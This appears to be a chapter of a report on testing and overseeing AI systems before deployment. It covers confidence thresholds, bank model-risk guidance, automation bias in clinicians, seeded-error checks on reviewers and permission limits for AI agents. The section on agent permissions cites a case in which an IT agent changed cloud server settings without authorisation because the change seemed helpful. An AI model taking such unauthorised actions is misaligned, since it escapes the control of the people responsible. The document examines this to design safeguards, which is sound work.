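An institution that tries many thresholds on the same cases will tend to pick one that did well partly by luck. READY therefore has the institution choose the threshold on one half of the cases, freeze it, and apply it once to the other half. The threshold qualifies only if the lower end of the confidence range for R, not just the best estimate, reaches the target. If the threshold fails, the institution can't adjust it and try again on the same cases.

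The hospital could use this method on its unflagged letters. Clinicians would divide the letters from the silent trial, use one half to choose how far below the flagging threshold they should read, and check that choice on the other half. The basic test of 59 urgent letters would be too small for this, since it would contain only four or five missed letters, compared with about 56 in the silent trial. The method would fail if the system gave the missed letters the same low scores as thousands of routine ones, because no threshold would separate them. The hospital would then need a better system, or clinicians would have to read many more letters.

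### What the READY study found

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question about past care. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes or no, or choose one of two answers for cases the record didn't settle. The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases, using half to choose each threshold and the other half to check it. They set a target of 76% and assumed human reviewers would get 90% of their cases right.

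The table shows four of the 16 systems. The first column of figures comes from the half used to choose the thresholds, and the others from the half used to check them.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to people | Reliability with review (lower limit) | Lowest reviewer success rate at which it still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% (82.6%) | 67.7% |
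| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% (79.7%) | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% (72.5%) | Doesn't qualify |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% (90.0%) | 76.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its stated confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. When answers were ranked by confidence, a randomly chosen right answer came above a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed a large difference in staff costs.

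GLM-5.2's results show why the second half of the cases matters. Its estimated reliability was just above the target, but the lower limit was well below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and the only workable threshold sent every case to a person, so the model qualified without saving any work.

The share of cases that need review to meet a single target is a rough guide, because the review threshold can be set only at confidence values the system actually gives. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence was more informative. But Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

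The 76% target was also modest, since it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. If the hospital accepted this rate for urgent letters, it could miss six of the 25 each day. Sonnet 5 did better than the target, but the published figures still imply that about 43 of the 264 audits nobody reviewed were wrong.

When the researchers raised the target success rate to 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. Much of this result follows from the study's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence against the agents than it appears. The researchers added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds, which raised the target to 90%, exactly the success rate they had assumed for the reviewers. Almost any unreviewed case would then have pulled the overall success rate below the target.

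No person reviewed any of the cases in the study, so the 90% is a guess. Reviewers may do worse than their average on cases that an agent finds difficult, because those cases may be difficult for people too. If reviewers had been right 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still have qualified, but GPT-5.4 would not.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that a result holds only for the kind of cases tested, and that they tried the method on only one kind of work. They do not cover monitoring after launch. Scale AI would benefit if institutions bought more evaluations of this kind, and several of the researchers also built the set of audit cases. Any institution can apply the formulas to its own results without trusting the researchers, but relying on their ranking of the 16 systems does require that trust. The ranking also may not hold for other work.

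READY also counts every error equally unless the user adds a limit on severe ones. The hospital would need such a limit, because a missed urgent letter does far more harm than a false alarm.

### Independent validation in banks

Banks have a long tradition of testing models before use. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, which supervises many US banks, issued guidance (SR 11-7) on the risks of relying on models, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. One of its central ideas is "effective challenge", which means critical review by people who can force changes to a model. It also asked banks to review each model at least once a year.

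The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Two other banking regulators issued it jointly. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they let the frequency of validation vary with the model's importance and use. They kept effective challenge, which requires reviewers with three qualities:

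- enough expertise to criticise the model
- enough independence to stay objective
- enough standing in the organisation to get changes made

Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should explain the model's limits to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Validators examine whether the design makes sense and compare the model's output with what later happened, for example by checking how many borrowers with a good score failed to repay. They may also compare the model with others. Banks should validate vendors' models too, even when the vendor won't reveal the code or data.

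The hospital could adopt most of this. It might ask a statistician and a senior clinician from a neighbouring hospital, neither of whom helped choose the system, to check how staff picked and labelled the test letters and to recalculate the results. They could also compare the system with a simple search for phrases such as "coughing blood". If the search catches 22 of 25 urgent letters with a similar number of false alarms, the hospital may not need the AI system. The accountable owner should have to answer the two reviewers' objections in writing before launch, because they provide no effective challenge if the owner can ignore them.

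The new guidance has two large gaps. The regulators describe it as principles, not enforceable standards, and a bank will face no supervisory criticism solely for not following it. The regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, because the regulators consider both new and quickly changing. It covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that explains loans to customers. The regulators wrote only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. An opinion article in American Banker complained that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, a consultancy's commentary from July 2026, reports that the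 regulators planned to request information on both kinds of AI.

The regulators had some reason to wait, because methods for checking scores that predict loan defaults don't transfer easily to free text. A bank can eventually count how often those scores were wrong, but a chatbot's answer may be accurate, incomplete and misleading at once. Still, the guidance doesn't prevent a bank from having independent people criticise the chatbot before customers use it.

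### Extra tests for language models

A language model's results can depend heavily on its instructions. *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* tested GPT-5.1 Thinking on 70 short, invented case descriptions. The model had to apply official definitions to decide whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. It got 55 cases right (78.6%) with one set of instructions and 67 (95.7%) with another that tied it closely to the surveillance rules.

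An institution therefore has to test the exact combination of model version, instructions and settings that staff will use. If someone later rewrites the instructions, even to improve them, the old results no longer apply. The 95.7% may also be too optimistic for real work, because the case descriptions were simpler than real patient records.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Testers should run each case several times to see how stable the answers are, but they can't count repeat runs as separate cases, a point Chatrath and colleagues make about their own method. A hospital that ran 12 letters five times each would have 60 results, but would know how the system handled only 12 letters.

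The *Evaluation and Monitoring* chapter also recommends red-teaming language models, which means having experts try to provoke harmful output. A pharmacist might ask about a drug that doesn't exist to see whether the model invents a dose. A nurse might ask an innocent-looking question to see whether the answer reveals another patient's details. As with the invented letters, red-teaming can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

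### How many hospitals test their own AI

The best national figures come from a yearly survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024. The survey asked these hospitals what share of their models someone had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

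| What hospitals evaluated, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% |

The shares that tested all or most models had risen since 2023, from 63% for accuracy and from 44% for bias. The newer figures are much better than those for safety cases in the NHS, but they probably overstate how much useful testing hospitals do. Hospitals reported the figures themselves, and about half of those invited didn't respond. The survey didn't ask how many cases a hospital used or whether it tested the model before relying on it. A hospital that checked 30 patients a year after launch could truthfully give the same answer as one that ran a four-week silent trial. A test at one hospital in a chain could also count for the others, although Epic's sepsis models performed differently from site to site.

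At 15% of the hospitals, the person who answered didn't know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy. The survey usually went to the chief information officer. If that person hasn't heard of a test, its results probably have little influence on what the hospital buys or switches off.

Only 41% of independent hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which covers an earlier study, reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had developed models themselves. The researchers attributed this to the similar skills needed to develop and evaluate models. Hospitals without those skills rely most on the vendor's figures and are least able to check them.

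The survey question covered only predictive models, and hospitals have since taken up generative AI quickly. In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used it, up from 32% a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was AI scribes. Hospitals can't assess a scribe's notes with the accuracy measures they use for a sepsis score, so we can learn little from the 2024 figures about how many have tested their scribes. A hospital board member could ask when staff last compared an AI scribe's notes with the recordings, how many notes they checked, and what errors they found.

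## Making human review catch errors

The invented hospital's system leaves two urgent letters a day in the routine pile, one more than its deployment conditions allow. The hospital hopes that clinicians will find the extra letter by reading some of the unflagged ones. Its plan depends on the share of the system's errors that reviewers catch, which the tests so far haven't measured.

### What a reviewer needs

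To catch an error, a reviewer needs independent information, time, skill, the authority to overrule the system, and confidence that nobody will penalise them for doing so. A reviewer who lacks any of these can still sign, so nobody can tell from the signature on record whether the reviewer had them.

Suppose a caseworker checks an AI-drafted letter refusing benefits against an AI-written summary of the claimant's file. If the summary leaves out the claimant's disability, the letter probably will too. Because the two then agree, the caseworker can correct the letter's grammar but can't see that the decision is wrong.

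A reviewer who has the full file still needs time to read it. If a file takes ten minutes and she has 60 letters to check in six hours, she can read at most 36 files. Her manager will notice within days if she falls behind, but may never notice if she signs the other 24 letters without reading the files. Even a little extra work can lead reviewers to let errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

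Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the error. A newly qualified doctor may read a referral letter twice without realising that the weight loss in one paragraph and the back pain in another could together suggest cancer. Reviewers can also lose their skills when a system does most of the work.

A reviewer who spots an error must be able to change the result. If a loan officer needs a manager's approval to override a credit score, and the manager takes two days to reply, the officer will probably raise only the most obvious errors.

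Reviewers can face informal penalties for overruling a system. If a loan officer approves someone the model rejected and the borrower defaults, she is held responsible for the loss, but if she follows the model and turns away a reliable customer, nobody will find out. Managers add to this pressure when they count overrides as delays. Yet the officer may still end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for an error she had little chance of catching.

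A manager can check these conditions by giving a competent colleague, seated at the reviewer's desk, a case the system got wrong. The colleague should try to find the error with the information on the screen, in the time staff normally have, and then change the result without asking anyone.

In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 62% of 1,754 senior leaders said that capable human judgment covered most or all of their AI agents, but only 23% said they applied it consistently to every agent. The leaders were assessing their own organisations, and some may have counted an agent as covered just because someone signs off on it.

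### Ben Green's critique of oversight rules

Laws often treat a human reviewer as the safeguard that makes an algorithm acceptable. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills, and argued that the evidence doesn't support this. The documents took three approaches:

- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can get around such a rule by having someone approve every result without looking at it.
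- Fourteen stressed that officials may overrule the algorithm. Green cites studies in which people typically did so in the wrong cases. In several US jurisdictions, judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention.
- Seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Some suggested explaining the algorithm's output to reviewers, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong output more.

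Green's evidence includes many studies of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. People may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The hospital's main concern is the second error. Training can reduce automation bias but, Green found, doesn't eliminate it.

Green also argued that oversight rules do harm by making bad systems look safe and shifting blame to the people who operate them. For example, Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green held the police leadership and the vendors more responsible than the detective.

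He also objects that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. This objection is strong for risk scores, since a judge can't look at a defendant and see that "high risk" is wrong. It is weaker for referral letters, because a clinician who is less accurate than the system on average may still notice that it ignored a letter's second page.

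Green would still allow human review, but he wanted agencies to show that their form of it works before they adopt an algorithm, and to let the public examine and approve the evidence. He also acknowledged that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of an algorithm's errors, an exception to his argument. Most of the studies he reviewed predate the language models that professionals now use, but newer experiments have tested some of the same claims.

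### What wrong advice does to professionals

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
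|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. These figures probably don't carry over directly to practice, because few hospitals would knowingly buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the difference may reflect the help radiologists got from the right ones.

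A 2025 trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The course evidently didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

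Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, also measured how clinicians did without AI. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to decide how to treat hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. It has three common causes, each with its own treatment. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. The comparison covers only conditions for which the model's predictions were likely to mislead.

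| | Alone | With the model's wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians failed to give | 31% | 41% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% |

In this experiment, clinicians did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. Tiredness may explain some of the drop, because everyone did the unaided cases first, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients than in an online survey.

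*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their own jobs. Many of the studies that found it had used paid online participants, who had little reason to check the AI's output.

People also reject correct AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

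Improving an AI system can make its reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. An institution that installs a more accurate model should therefore measure again what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### When a person and a system do worse together

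A reviewer can make a good system less accurate by overruling it when it is right. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

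On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one decision task described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

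*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. A second analysis by the same researchers suggests that newer systems are no easier to work with, although the earlier result might have meant they were. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35).

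Only 171 of those results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. But the two analyses found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies, which makes that pattern more credible.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining people and AI, but the studies usually measured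 short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

These results don't prove that institutions should remove reviewers. The experiments mostly measured average performance, and a hospital might accept a slightly worse average to avoid a rare fatal error. But it can't assume that a system with a reviewer will do at least as well as either alone. Before launch, the hospital should test people alone, the system alone and the two together on the same kinds of cases.

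The hospital should also concentrate its reviewers' time on cases where they are likely to help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the better results.

### The hospital's review budget

At three minutes a letter, reading all 500 takes 25 hours of work a day, and reading only the 61 flagged ones takes about 3. A compromise is to read the flagged letters and the unflagged ones the system was least confident about.

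The hospital assumes that 70% of the missed urgent letters are in the 20% of the routine pile where the AI was least confident, and that 90% are in the least confident 40%. It also assumes that clinicians who read one of these missed letters will recognise its urgency only 60% of the time, because the urgency may be hard for people to see too.

| Unflagged letters read each day | Extra hours | Missed urgent letters among them | Urgent letters caught | Urgent letters still in the routine pile |
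|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 88 (20%) | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 176 (40%) | 8.8 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| All 439 | 22 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Reading 176 extra letters is enough to meet the limit of one urgent letter a day, but 88 is too few. Clinicians then spend about 12 hours a day on letters, so the hospital saves 13 hours instead of the 22 it had hoped for. Choosing letters by confidence still helps a great deal, because clinicians who picked unflagged letters at random would have to read about 366 a day, which would take 18.3 hours.

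Reading the whole pile would take another 13 hours a day and find only one more urgent letter about every eight days. Even then, the hospital would fail to meet its limit if the catch rate fell below 50%.

The 176-letter plan leaves almost no room for other mistakes. It would miss about 26 urgent letters in four weeks, and the conditions allow 28. The flagged letters will include about 644 urgent ones over the same period, and if clinicians mistakenly mark three of those as routine, the hospital will exceed its limit.

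Improving the catch rate could take less clinician time than reading more letters. At an 80% catch rate, clinicians who read only 88 unflagged letters a day would leave 0.88 urgent letters a day in the pile. The hospital could try giving them six minutes for each of 88 letters, which takes the same 8.8 hours as three minutes for each of 176. The slower reading would find more urgent letters than reading all 176 quickly if it raised the catch rate above about 77%.

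The silent trial can show where the missed letters fall in the confidence ranking, but not how many of them clinicians will catch after launch.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The override rate, which is how often reviewers change the system's output, is easy to count. Green notes that some European and British guidance treats it as a sign of real oversight and warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

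About 1.8 of the hospital's 176 unflagged letters each day are urgent. A clinician who caught all of them would change 1.0% of the labels, one who caught 60% would change 0.6%, and one who signed without reading would change none. All three could easily record no changes on the same day. A low rate of changes may mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

A high override rate can also mislead, by suggesting vigorous oversight. Clinicians overrule the system on 62% of the flagged letters, but every flag they overrule is a false alarm. The judges who refused to release defendants also had a high override rate.

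To interpret overrides, someone has to establish which outputs were wrong. The hospital can then count how many right and wrong outputs reviewers accepted, and how many of each they rejected. Wrong outputs are so rare among the unflagged letters that collecting enough of them from ordinary work would take months.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real outputs to measure how often reviewers catch it. Airport security uses a similar method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The hospital could do it in four steps:

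1. Take urgent letters that the system missed in the silent trial, and change the names and other identifying details.
2. Put no more than one a day among the unflagged letters, without telling the clinicians which it is.
3. Record whether the clinician who reads it marks it as urgent.
4. Remove it before a clerk books an appointment, and tell the clinician the result.

Suppose clinicians catch 12 of 20 seeded letters. The best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. The 176-letter plan would leave 1.35 urgent letters a day in the routine pile if the true rate were 36%, and 0.54 if it were 81%. A test of 20 letters is large enough to reveal that clinicians are catching almost nothing, but too small to establish that the hospital meets its limit.

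The plan requires a catch rate of at least 56%. If the true rate is 60%, the hospital would need roughly 470 seeded letters to show convincingly that it meets this requirement, which would take more than a year at one letter a day. A higher rate would take far fewer letters to confirm. If clinicians caught 40 of 50, the confidence interval would run from about 66% to 90%, well above the requirement. This is another reason to improve the reading conditions before launch.

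Seeded letters have to be about as difficult as real misses. Clinicians will catch nearly all seeded letters that say "SUSPECTED CANCER" in the first line, so the hospital will learn nothing useful from them. Seeded letters also have to be rare, because people may search less carefully for something they seldom find. The Pakistani trial put errors into half of the suggestions, but only about one in 100 of the unflagged letters the hospital reviews is urgent.

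Clinicians may resent being tested in secret, so the hospital should tell them that it uses seeded letters, though not when. It shouldn't use the results to rank individuals. If five clinicians share 20 seeded letters, each reads about four, and the difference between catching two and catching three could easily be luck. If the group's catch rate is low, the hospital should first check whether clinicians have enough time and can see the whole letter.

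### Designs for review

Reviewers with the same skills may catch more errors under one arrangement than another. The table compares four common designs.

| Design | What happens | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Reviewers record their own answer before seeing the system's | Mixed results in trials | Reviewers must read every case in full |
| Second reader | Another person reads the case without seeing the first answer | The experiments above didn't test it | It doubles the reading time |
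| Forced reasons | Reviewers explain their decision in writing | Little direct evidence | Extra effort may discourage overrides |
| Routing by confidence | People read the cases about which the system is least sure | It saves work but can change reviewers' errors | Confident errors go unread |

Green considered it promising to have people make their own assessment before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* tested this with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT. Clinicians scored 82% when they made their assessment first and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using their usual resources (75%), and the AI alone scored 90%. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered AI output alongside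 their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

Recording the first answer also makes automation bias measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, counted the cases that participants judged correctly alone but got wrong after seeing a wrong AI prediction. A hospital that keeps clinicians' first answers can count the same thing.

The hospital could put the 61 flagged and 176 unflagged letters into one queue and hide the flags until a clinician has judged each letter. About one letter in ten in that queue would be urgent, so clinicians would have more reason to stay alert. They would have to finish the queue the same day so that flagged patients didn't wait longer. A second clinician could then reread the flagged letters that the first had marked as routine. This would take about two hours a day and protect against the mistakes that the plan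 cannot tolerate.

A second reader helps only if the two clinicians miss different urgent letters. If each independently catches 60% of the urgent letters they read, together they catch 84%. Two clinicians who both read the 88 least confident letters would take 8.8 hours and leave 0.82 urgent letters a day in the pile, slightly fewer than if one clinician read 176. If they miss exactly the same letters, the second reading adds nothing and 1.16 remain. The real figure is probably in between, because a letter that confuses one clinician is more likely to confuse another.

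Requiring reviewers to give reasons can backfire if only those who disagree with the system have to do it. Allegheny County required written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, a practice that Green said researchers should evaluate. In the experiment with 2,784 people, participants made fewer corrections when correcting took more effort, which suggests that such requirements might discourage overrides. The hospital could instead ask all clinicians to highlight the sentence that decided the matter, whether or not they agree with the system.

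Routing by confidence can save a lot of reading, although Chatrath and colleagues found that the amount varies between systems. But people may behave differently when they know that a system has declined to answer. Jabbour and colleagues gave some clinicians a version that withheld predictions likely to mislead and displayed a message that the model was deferring to them. These clinicians were 55% accurate, compared with 50% with wrong predictions and 62% without AI.

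Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and a real system would choose less accurately. Clinicians who had used AI tools before were much less affected, but the study was too small to show whether experience was the reason. The result gives the hospital a reason not to show the word "routine" on the 176 letters that clinicians are supposed to check.

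A warning beside the output may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw neither (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, it can't show which one helped. The light will also be green beside a wrong answer if all the models make the same mistake.

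### Human review or limits built in beforehand

Some critics would put less effort into review and more into preventing errors. Santoro, in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, argues that human intervention at the last stage is often too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard. He imagines a system that sends too many police patrols to minority neighbourhoods. Having an officer question each dispatch would not fix the cause, so Santoro would correct the training data and objectives before anyone uses the system. If operators rely on regular cues to spot the system's mistakes, he would build those cues into the model.

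Reviewers do sometimes catch errors that the designers failed to prevent. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified such errors, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. These results are encouraging, although the 6.5% figure excludes any inventions the cardiologists didn't notice.

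Santoro's article offers an argument and hypothetical cases but does not compare the two approaches. His argument is most convincing for errors that people can describe in advance. The hospital could send every letter that contains "coughing blood" to a clinician, whatever the system's score. That rule would work as well late on a Friday as on a Monday morning, and would add little reading. But it would miss a letter in which a family doctor wrote "bringing up red phlegm", which a clinician would probably understand at once.

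Institutions should usually build the limits first, because reviewers don't have to catch the errors that limits prevent. They can then give reviewers enough time to look for the errors that nobody thought to list, and measure how many the reviewers find. Limits matter more when decisions come too quickly for people to read. If an AI agent makes 1,000 payments an hour, a cap on the size of each payment will prevent more harm than a clerk watching them.

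If the hospital can't describe a serious error well enough to block it, and its clinicians rarely catch it in tests, requiring them to sign off won't make the system safe. In that case, Green advises institutions to improve the algorithm or stop using it.

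## Preparing limits, monitoring and a way back

Some errors will get past both the hospital's built-in limits and its reviewers. Before the first live case, the hospital therefore needs ways to keep such errors small, notice them, and carry on without the system. Otherwise, staff will have to devise them after launch, while patients are already on the wrong list.

### What an agent may do

The hospital's system only labels letters. Suppose the hospital also wants an AI agent to take over booking appointments from a clerk. The clerk would probably stop and ask if something looked odd, but the agent might not, and it could make hundreds of bookings a day. The agent therefore needs narrower permissions than the clerk.

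The agent should have its own account. If it logs in as the clerk, nobody can tell from the records which of them moved a patient's appointment, and IT can't shut the agent out without shutting out the clerk too.

That account should have only the access the task requires. The booking agent has to read a patient's label and contact details and fill a free slot, but it doesn't need to open medical histories or cancel appointments. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes an agent that resolves IT tickets and can also reach the console that controls a company's cloud servers. While trying to fix a problem, the agent changes the servers' settings without authorisation. Without access to the console, it couldn't do this, however helpful the change seemed.

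An agent can misuse access that it needs, so limiting access isn't enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it might do there. If the booking agent may move appointments, it could move 40 routine patients to make room for one urgent patient. The booking software should check every action when the agent attempts it, and refuse any that doesn't concern the patient in the current task. This check belongs in the booking software because a language model can misread or fail to follow its instructions.

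A volume limit reduces the damage from errors that pass those checks. The maximum number of wrong bookings is roughly the agent's hourly limit multiplied by the hours staff take to notice the problem and stop the agent. With a limit of 60 an hour, the hospital might have to correct 240 bookings if staff take four hours, but only 10 if they take ten minutes.

Agents that spend money need financial limits too. Market Business News distinguishes between letting a purchasing agent read a supplier's catalogue and letting it place orders without approval, which requires spending limits, records and a way to interrupt mistakes. The institution needs to limit the daily total as well as the size of each order, because the agent could otherwise split a £50,000 purchase into 100 orders of £500.

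Someone must be able to reconstruct a case from the logs. For each action, the hospital should record the time, the agent's identity and version, the information and instructions it had, what it tried to do, whether the software allowed it, and the name of anyone who approved it. The log must also keep the patient's label from that time, since a clinician may correct it later. To test the logs, the owner can pick a booking from last month and ask a colleague who had no part in it to explain, using only the logs, why the patient got that date. If the colleague has to guess or phone the vendor, the logs are incomplete.

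After a pilot ends and the project team moves on, the agent's account may keep working with nobody watching it. The hospital should set an expiry date when it creates the account, so access ends unless the owner renews it. After that date, someone should try the old credentials and confirm that they fail.

### Two surveys of agent controls

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations give agents work before they have these arrangements. Both come from companies with something to sell.

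Working with the research firm Oxford Economics, EY surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in July and August and published the results in December. All of their organisations already used AI agents, and 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. While 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live, only 6% reported all three of monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents.

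The 6% is low partly because an organisation had to report all three controls to count. EY didn't check whether any of the controls worked, but it found that, among organisations whose agents had taken incorrect actions, 77% of those with all three had stopped every one before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY acknowledges that this is only a correlation, and the 6% amounts to about 105 organisations. Organisations that monitor poorly may not know about the errors that got through, so the true figure for the others could be lower than 62%.

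The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells software for controlling agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* dates the report to August 2026. Cequence's co-founder described the findings as "the exact blind spot Cequence is built to close", according to Global Security Mag's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results:

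| What the leaders said about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It requires a separate identity for every agent and enforces this | 54.5% |
| It gives agents only the access they need | 32.7% |
| It checks whether an agent is authorised at the moment it acts | 34.2% |
| It can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, automatically | 32.2% |
| It needs hours and manual work to do so | 54.5% |
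| It lacks a reliable inventory of its agents | 47% |
| It can't easily produce a full record of one agent's last 30 days | 46% |

Confidence again did not reliably reflect the controls in place. Only about a third limited agents to the access they needed, but 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more than that.

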